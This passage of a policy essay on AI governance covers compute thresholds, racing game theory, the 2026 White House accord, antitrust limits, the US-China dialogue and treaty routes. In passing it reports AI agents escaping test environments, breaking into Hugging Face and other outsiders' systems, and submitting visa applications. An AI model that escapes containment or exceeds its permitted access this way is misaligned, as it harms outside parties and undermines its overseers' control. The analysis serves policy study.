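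Other projects have gone further than Covenant-72B in model size or in public participation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model of 100 billion parameters trained on single chips in five American data centres. The run was only a demonstration, and the developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. By then it had used roughly one seven-hundredth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Cruz also fairly criticises Covenant for requiring a machine that costs about $50 an hour, which means almost nobody can join. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports a run that ordinary people could join. Its 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, took 40 days to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters.

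In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and at those rates would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because volunteers would have to supply an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly what GPT-4 needed in 2023. Frontier companies have little reason to train this way, since they can afford proper data centres.

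The runs so far have been easy to watch because their developers wanted publicity and participants. Covenant-72B, for example, kept its records on a public blockchain. A group that wanted to hide its run could choose its members and use private servers, although it would then have fewer chips. For the next few years, then, training over the internet threatens rules with low compute thresholds more than it threatens rules for the frontier.

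### The decay of a compute threshold

Low thresholds matter because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. One widely quoted estimate by Epoch AI, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares with two similar ones, is that the requirement halves about every eight months. If an ability needs 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* months it needs:

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

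The requirement falls to 10²⁵ when 2^(t/8) = 10, so *t* = 8 × log₂10 ≈ 27 months. After another 27 months it falls to 10²⁴, less than the Marin run was designed to use.

Eight months is a historical estimate, and most newer ones are faster. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that the requirement falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is a factor of 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly developers reach a level others have already reached, which is closer to what a steward needs to know. One way of averaging the data gives the title's 60 and another gives 16, and the author expects about 20 for the coming year.

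| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8 times | 27 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 22 |
| Epoch AI, newer best guess | 10 times | 12 |
| MIRI, expected for the coming year | 20 times | 9 |
| MIRI, highest average | 60 times | 7 |

None of these figures is solid. Epoch AI's range is 2 to 50 times a year, so the fall to 10²⁵ could be 7 to 40 months away. Researchers have to guess how much compute many of the models used, and benchmark scores can exaggerate progress. Much of the improvement may also come from better data, including answers distilled from stronger models, in which case followers depend on someone else paying for the frontier model first. Some of the improvement may appear only in very large training runs, which would reassure a steward worried about small developers.

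A compute threshold can still separate models of similar capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. It calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But if these estimates are right, a register with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have included Grok 4 and left out Kimi K2.5.

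A steward could raise its threshold as training runs grew if it only wanted to follow the few most capable developers. But to find everyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it would have to keep lowering the threshold, and within a few years it would be licensing university projects.

### Watching only the frontier

Supporters of a steward can reply that it doesn't need to find every developer. New dangers appear first in the most capable models, which a handful of companies train in very large data centres. If inspectors learn that these models can break into a certain kind of computer system, they can warn everyone else before the ability spreads. On this view, the millions of projects on GitHub hardly matter, because almost none of them will do anything a frontier model hasn't already done.

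This is probably the best answer to the claim that AI is too dispersed to track, though its strength depends on how long the warning lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models took an average of four months to match the best closed models in 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

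| Source | Abilities compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, secret tests | 8–10 months |

The longer delay on secret tests is probably more realistic, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Even that delay, ten months, is shorter than the year between the UN Panel's reports. A steward would have to work as fast as the Panel did on its brief about AI agents.

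All these estimates compare released models. Companies test a model internally before they sell it, so a steward with access to unreleased models would get more warning than the table suggests. Gray Swan and other outside testers don't have that access, which is one of the stronger arguments for giving a central body legal powers over a very small number of companies.

The warning also has to reach people who can act on it in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a free model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them, so an attacker could have exploited the faults before users were protected.

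Some harms do not start with frontier AI. A police force can use facial recognition software that is several years old at a demonstration, and inspectors at OpenAI or Anthropic would learn nothing about it.

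## Competition between companies and between states

A steward that monitored only the frontier would see which companies were moving fastest, but monitoring would not slow them down. A developer may want everyone to take more care but still hurry, because it may fall behind if it is the only one being careful. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that in July 2026 senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

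### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has simple models of this problem. Suppose two developers each decide whether to be cautious, by testing a model thoroughly before they train a bigger one, or to race. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two such games. Each payoff combines profit, reputation and the risk of disaster, and the games differ only in the payoff for racing while the rival is cautious.

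| Developer's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being cautious. Better information doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious still gains 1 by racing.

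A steward would have to change the payoffs. If it catches a racing developer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, racing costs *p* × *F* on average, and it stops being the better choice when

*p* × *F* ≥ 1

A steward that catches half of the racers needs a penalty of 2, while one that catches a tenth needs a penalty of 10, more than double the best payoff in the game. Governments may be reluctant to punish a company that hard.

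The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Here, racing alone pays only 2, perhaps because a rushed model fails and hurts its own developer. If a developer thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *q*, caution pays 3*q* on average and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Caution is worthwhile when

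3*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, or *q* ≥ 50%

Two developers who both want to be cautious could still race simply because they don't trust each other. A steward with no power to punish could prevent that by giving each of them credible evidence of the other's precautions. Mild penalties would also help. If they lowered the payoff from racing by half a point on average, each developer would need to be only 25% confident that the other would be cautious before it chose caution itself.

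Trust is harder to build among more than two parties. Suppose six companies are in a stag hunt, and if even one races, the others lose the benefit of being cautious. If companies decide independently, each must be about 87% sure of each rival's caution to be 50% sure that all five rivals will be cautious.

Developers have more reason to be cautious if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each stays cautious until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. A developer that breaks this pattern by racing earns 4 once and 1 in each round after that, while staying cautious earns 3 every round. Caution is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least a third. If a developer could hide its racing for two rounds instead of one, that chance would have to be at least 58%. So even in this game, a steward could help by detecting racing quickly,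 without fining anyone. But if the first company to build superintelligence wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish it.

### Which game fits AI

Ordinary product launches look more like the prisoner's dilemma. Customers can see what a new model does, but they can't easily see how well its developer tested it, and some of the harm falls on other people. For example, Hugging Face was harmed by tests it had not chosen to run when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

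Losing control of a very capable model is closer to the stag hunt, since its developer would suffer along with everyone else. But this affects a developer's choice only if the developer believes in the danger. Two companies with the same technology could be playing different games if one thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the other thinks it is negligible.

Company leaders' public statements don't settle whether the competition is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. Developers in a stag hunt would say this, but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that meant to race, because it does best when its rivals hold back.

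Costly actions are better evidence. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. So a company can pause for a while without waiting for its rivals. But a pause to fix its own security is much easier to justify to investors than a pause because the next model might be dangerous.

Both games probably apply, but to different decisions. A steward that only provides information would have the best chance of coordinating companies on dangers that their leaders already fear, and much less chance of keeping them from giving in to the everyday temptation to shorten a test.

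### When tracking makes a race more dangerous

Even where information could build trust, the wrong kind may do harm. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached this result in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If *μ* is small, teams differ little in ability, so a team can easily win by choosing a lower safety level than its rivals.

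The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*. To a team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the winner's safety level in equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing its own choice, depends on what they know:

- If they know neither team's ability, it is *μ*/2*e*.
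- If each knows only its own ability, *c*, it is *c*/(1 + *e*).
- If both know both abilities, it is the winner's lead in ability divided by *e*.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. The formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, full enmity | *μ* = 2, full enmity | *μ* = 1, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
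| Own ability only | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both abilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. When both abilities are public, a leader far ahead can be careful and still win, but a leader with a rival just behind has to cut its safety precautions almost to nothing. Close races are more common than races with a large lead, so on average this knowledge reduces safety. Compared with each team knowing only its own ability, knowing both can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between the teams. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners on safety matters more than skill in winning the race.

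This counts against the common assumption in proposals for a steward that more tracking is always safer. A public register of every company's progress would reveal the information that makes the leading companies in the model cut corners.

Among other simplifications, the model has one race with one winner, and the teams cannot check each other's safety. It also assumes that teams with no information judge the odds correctly, whereas real rivals often imagine the worst. The Manhattan Project's founders were racing to beat a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs the next year helped to show that the United States was ahead. Information can calm people who overestimate their rivals, but it doesn't always change what they build. The United States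 still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

A steward could tell companies about one another's precautions, which is what the stag hunt requires, and keep their progress confidential. But it could never separate the two completely. If it told companies that a rival had finished testing whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, they would learn that the rival had a new model worth testing. Such disclosures hardly matter for released models, since anyone can measure what those models do. They matter most for unreleased models, which are also the ones a steward with legal powers would be set up to examine.

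### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the race in 2026 was an agreement among the racers. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had that day ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the company signatories were:

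- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

The two-page accord sets out four voluntary steps, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. Finally, a committee of independent board directors should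 receive all the resulting reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. They clearly included the passage about breaking into systems because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

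The accord creates no new legal requirements, and neither Trump nor the companies announced a penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". He explained that the companies' own survival was at stake and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

In the prisoner's dilemma, outside auditors would raise the chance of detection, but a company that was caught would face no formal penalty, only embarrassment, lost customers and perhaps a lawsuit. The accord could do more in the stag hunt if companies saw one another's audits. But under the four steps, the auditor reports to the company's own board, which doesn't have to share the findings with rivals, the government or the public. Companies could choose to share them at the regular meetings.

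Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics". Associated Press points out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Companies scored an average of little more than half on the earlier White House commitments, which is a reason to wait for results.

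### The committee of ten

When Trump announced the accord, he said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". It would be the closest thing to a national AI steward in the country with the most frontier developers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes a less definite plan, reporting that he was considering a ten-person board and named no members.

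The committee does not appear to exist. On 4 October Trump instead announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say that the task force was the committee he had promised, but it has taken on the job of following up the accord.

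The task force has moved fairly quickly. Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

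The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, which would end in mid-February. Gold (2026) adds in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them.

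On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor safety, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
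| 31 January 2027 | To aim for a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, because each company has promised to have an auditor by 1 January. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The government does have unwritten ways to punish a company, as it showed when the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. Such threats are a poor substitute for a stated penalty, because a developer can't tell in advance what would provoke one or whether a rival would be treated the same way. Trump also said the task force would both keep America in the lead and protect the public, and the Atomic Energy Commission found a similar pair of duties hard to combine. The task force's independence is open to question too. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA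 Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

### When cooperation breaks the law

If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, their most direct way out is a binding agreement to be cautious. American antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete, may prohibit such an agreement.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that Amodei's essay and the replies to it amount to an illegal agreement, and that the July statement was an earlier stage of it. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

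The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They challenge the slowdown partly on safety grounds. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies decide how safe it is.

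The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Courts do not punish rivals merely for saying or doing similar things, and four executives who publicly welcome an idea have not obviously agreed to anything. But if they did make an agreement, good intentions would be a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competing on price, and the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

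One reason to keep antitrust law strict is that an agreement among rivals to slow development can also slow work on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

In his essay, Amodei suggested that the US government mediate "or at least enable" safety talks between companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Huamani, Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. A 2015 law provides some precedent, since it protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats. But a waiver to discuss the pace of development would be much broader, and the largest companies could use it to protect themselves from smaller rivals. Guidance from regulators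 would be a milder step. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Ferguson, already sits on the task force, could tell companies when it would not take action against them, though it could not stop subscribers from suing.

A steward's ability to coordinate companies depends largely on whether it is a private body or a regulator. Marchant and Wallach hoped their committee could encourage companies to hold back a product until someone had dealt with its risks. In the United States, rival companies that agreed to this through a private committee could be taken to court. A regulator with authority from Congress could order the same delay without the companies having to make an agreement with each other. For a private body, sharing incident reports and test methods is much less risky than agreeing when to release a model, and it provides most of what companies need to cooperate in a stag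 hunt.

### The US-China dialogue

Congress could settle the matter for American companies, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. The two governments have to build trust by other means, and they agreed on two such measures in September 2026.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington for three days, and on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about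 AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to cover assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

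It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. The governments still had not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, and neither appears to have reported a meeting by early December. They also had not said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger a warning, or what the country receiving the warning should do.

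These details matter because the channel is meant for moments of confusion. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might take this for an attack unless it received a warning, and it would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice.

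The channel could prevent a misunderstanding and still not slow the race, because each government would learn about the other's accidents but not whether the other was being cautious. A government might also hesitate to use it, because admitting that a model escaped reveals what the model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, which seems sensible because small exchanges would let each side test the other's honesty before much depended on it.

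### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race may still care about safety. They argue that China will build powerful AI anyway, and that a country that falls behind may lose its security and any say over how the technology develops. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the draft. He explained that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, 2026).

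The games partly support this argument. Even in a stag hunt, racing is the right choice for a country that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be cautious. *Racing to the Precipice* also offers some support, because in its model the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead when both sides' abilities are public. A country with a comfortable lead can therefore do more testing than one with a close rival. On this view, controls on chip exports to China are a safety policy.

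One reply is that officials in Beijing can make the same argument. If each country races because it expects the other to, both expectations come true, and neither country learns whether the other would have accepted limits. A country that distrusts its rival has good reason not to stop unilaterally, but also to look for limits that each side can check.

For a lead to improve safety, the leader also has to give some of it up. The leader in the model slows down because it values safety and knows exactly how far ahead it is. A real leader may try to get further ahead instead, and its lead may be short. In 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, took an average of four months to match the best closed ones. A lead of that length would allow a few extra weeks of testing for each model, but not a year-long pause.

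Some precautions don't slow a country down much. The UN Panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face breach was that companies had neglected basic cybersecurity. Securing its test environments will make it easier for a company to contain its agents and may also protect its models from theft. Anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China should want American companies' models to be hard to steal.

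## Who could give one body legal authority

A government can order its companies to secure their models against theft, but an international steward could not, because treaties bind only the states that consent to them. Those states then bind companies through their own law. For example, if Kenya joins a treaty, Brazil has no duties under it, and a company in Nairobi usually has none until Kenyan law imposes them.

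A government can accept a treaty and still fail to apply it at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners, because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In 2008 the US Supreme Court agreed with Texas that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound its courts, since Congress had passed no law to carry out such rulings. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August, and the United States thereby broke its international obligation.

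Treaties bind private companies more reliably when legislatures write them into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to ban chemical weapons on their territory and admit international inspectors to commercial chemical plants. Inspectors have visited industrial sites thousands of times, including sites in the United States. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside it. But the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An American law on AI inspections would probably contain the same exception, and a president could use it to keep inspectors out of almost any frontier laboratory.

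The European Union is the main exception. Its regulations bind companies directly, because the member states have transferred some of their lawmaking power to it and their courts enforce its rules. No proposal for a global AI body assumes that the United States or China would do the same.

### Four routes to authority

A steward could get authority over developers in four ways.

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
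|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Each state that joins | Those states, and their companies through national law | The leading AI states can stay out |
| Security Council decision | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto | Every UN member | Any of five states can block it |
| Access to a market | One government or bloc with many customers | Companies that want to sell there | Companies can withhold products, and their governments can retaliate |
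| Contract or pledge | The company | That company | The company can refuse or leave |

A treaty would give a steward the firmest legal basis. It could create and fund an inspectorate and oblige members to pass the necessary laws. To join a treaty, the United States usually needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it voted down a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a later president can abandon them more easily.

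Treaties also take a long time. The aviation convention of 1944 did not come into force until 1947. Talks on the UN climate convention began in 1991, and it came into force in 1994. An AI treaty that took three years would have to avoid technical detail, or the detail would be out of date by the time the treaty came into force. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, has partly solved this problem because its council can change the technical standards in the aviation convention's annexes without a new treaty. A state that can't or won't meet a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference.

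The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and is open to countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. The convention largely lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and it excludes national defence. When Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed its progress in 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to come into force. A stricter treaty, with inspectors, would probably progress even more slowly.

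The UN Security Council could act much faster, and its decisions can bind states that object to them. In one afternoon in April 2004, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It could adopt a similar resolution requiring every state to license large training runs or report serious AI incidents.

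To do so, the Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, and all five permanent members, including the United States and China, would have to refrain from using their vetoes. All five could accept Resolution 1540 because it restricted terrorists rather than them. A similar AI resolution might pass, but it would add little, because Resolution 1540 already applies to someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. A resolution to restrict OpenAI or Alibaba would need the consent of the company's own government, which is the one most likely to protect it.

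A government with a large market can influence foreign companies without anyone else's agreement. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with an age check, more privacy information and a way for Europeans to keep their conversations out of training. Certifying whole countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, would put the same pressure on governments.

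However, this route gives authority to Italy or the EU rather than a global body, unless many governments agree to demand the same thing. Companies can also withhold products from a market. In 2024 Meta did not license its new image-reading models to users in the EU because of uncertainty about European rules. A company's own government may object too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. And closing a market to a company's products does not stop people there from downloading model weights.

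Companies can also bind themselves by contract. The International Seabed Authority, which the Law of the Sea convention created, controls mining rights on the ocean floor, so it can sign contracts directly with companies that want to explore there for metals. But the United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law. Within days, The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority, applied for such a permit. A steward with no chips, data or customers of its own would have even less to offer a company in return for signing.

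Pledges are the weakest route by themselves, but a law can make them enforceable. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that doesn't follow its own. Each company still writes its own rules, within limits. A steward could draft a template framework for companies to adopt voluntarily, and California could punish any that adopted it and didn't follow it.

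### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen the treaty route. On 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa.

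Magliveras sets out the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and deal with AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its functions are to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build expertise, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, rules and technical standards, which is close to a steward's task but covers only civilian AI.

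On paper, WAICO is closer than any earlier organisation to being a central coordinator with ethics in its mandate. But it has no power to inspect data centres or punish developers, and its listed functions do not include collecting incident reports. It has the first of the five powers a steward might hold, and part of the second.

The organisation has only two permanent organs. A Council of all the members meets every year and makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create other bodies as needed. At least two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to make a decision. Members first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

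Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.3, so 20 have to attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so if only 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20. The table repeats the calculation for the smallest possible membership and for the 38 founding members that China counted in November.

| Members | Needed to attend | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
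|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Slightly less than half of the members could therefore pass a decision at a poorly attended meeting. If all 29 attended and voted, a proposal would need 20 votes, so ten members could block it. China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto.

The agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start with three members. Magliveras worries that it could then decide something with a single vote in favour. If only two members were present and both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both votes. A single vote would be enough only if the other member abstained and WAICO ignored abstentions when counting votes, as the UN General Assembly does. His broader concern is fair, since an organisation of three countries could hardly call itself a world body.

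Eight more countries signed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. At that point, WAICO still needed two more ratifications.

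WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which uses classes to set each country's share of its budget. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's work, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates AI rules, the arrangement that made campaign groups wary of the nanotechnology council. Members can leave on a year's notice.

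SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* quotes a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Their populations total about 3.3 billion, closer to two-fifths of the world's people. For a steward, though, where the developers are matters more than population. China is the only member with companies near the frontier. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country are missing from SESEC's list of members.

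Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules without a new treaty, and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. This is possible but optimistic, because the rules would not bind the United States, and Chinese companies would follow them only as far as Beijing wished. WAICO may have more influence through what it supplies. If a ministry in Ethiopia runs a Chinese model, and Chinese instructors taught its engineers to test it with Chinese tools, the ministry will probably adopt the technical standards that come with them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Western governments that object would have a stronger case if they offered Ethiopia comparable models, training and tools.

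### The Security Council debate

The governments with the most influence over the other three routes stated their positions in New York. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly, "There is no global government", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belongs to the Council because AI makes knowledge about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons easier to get, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

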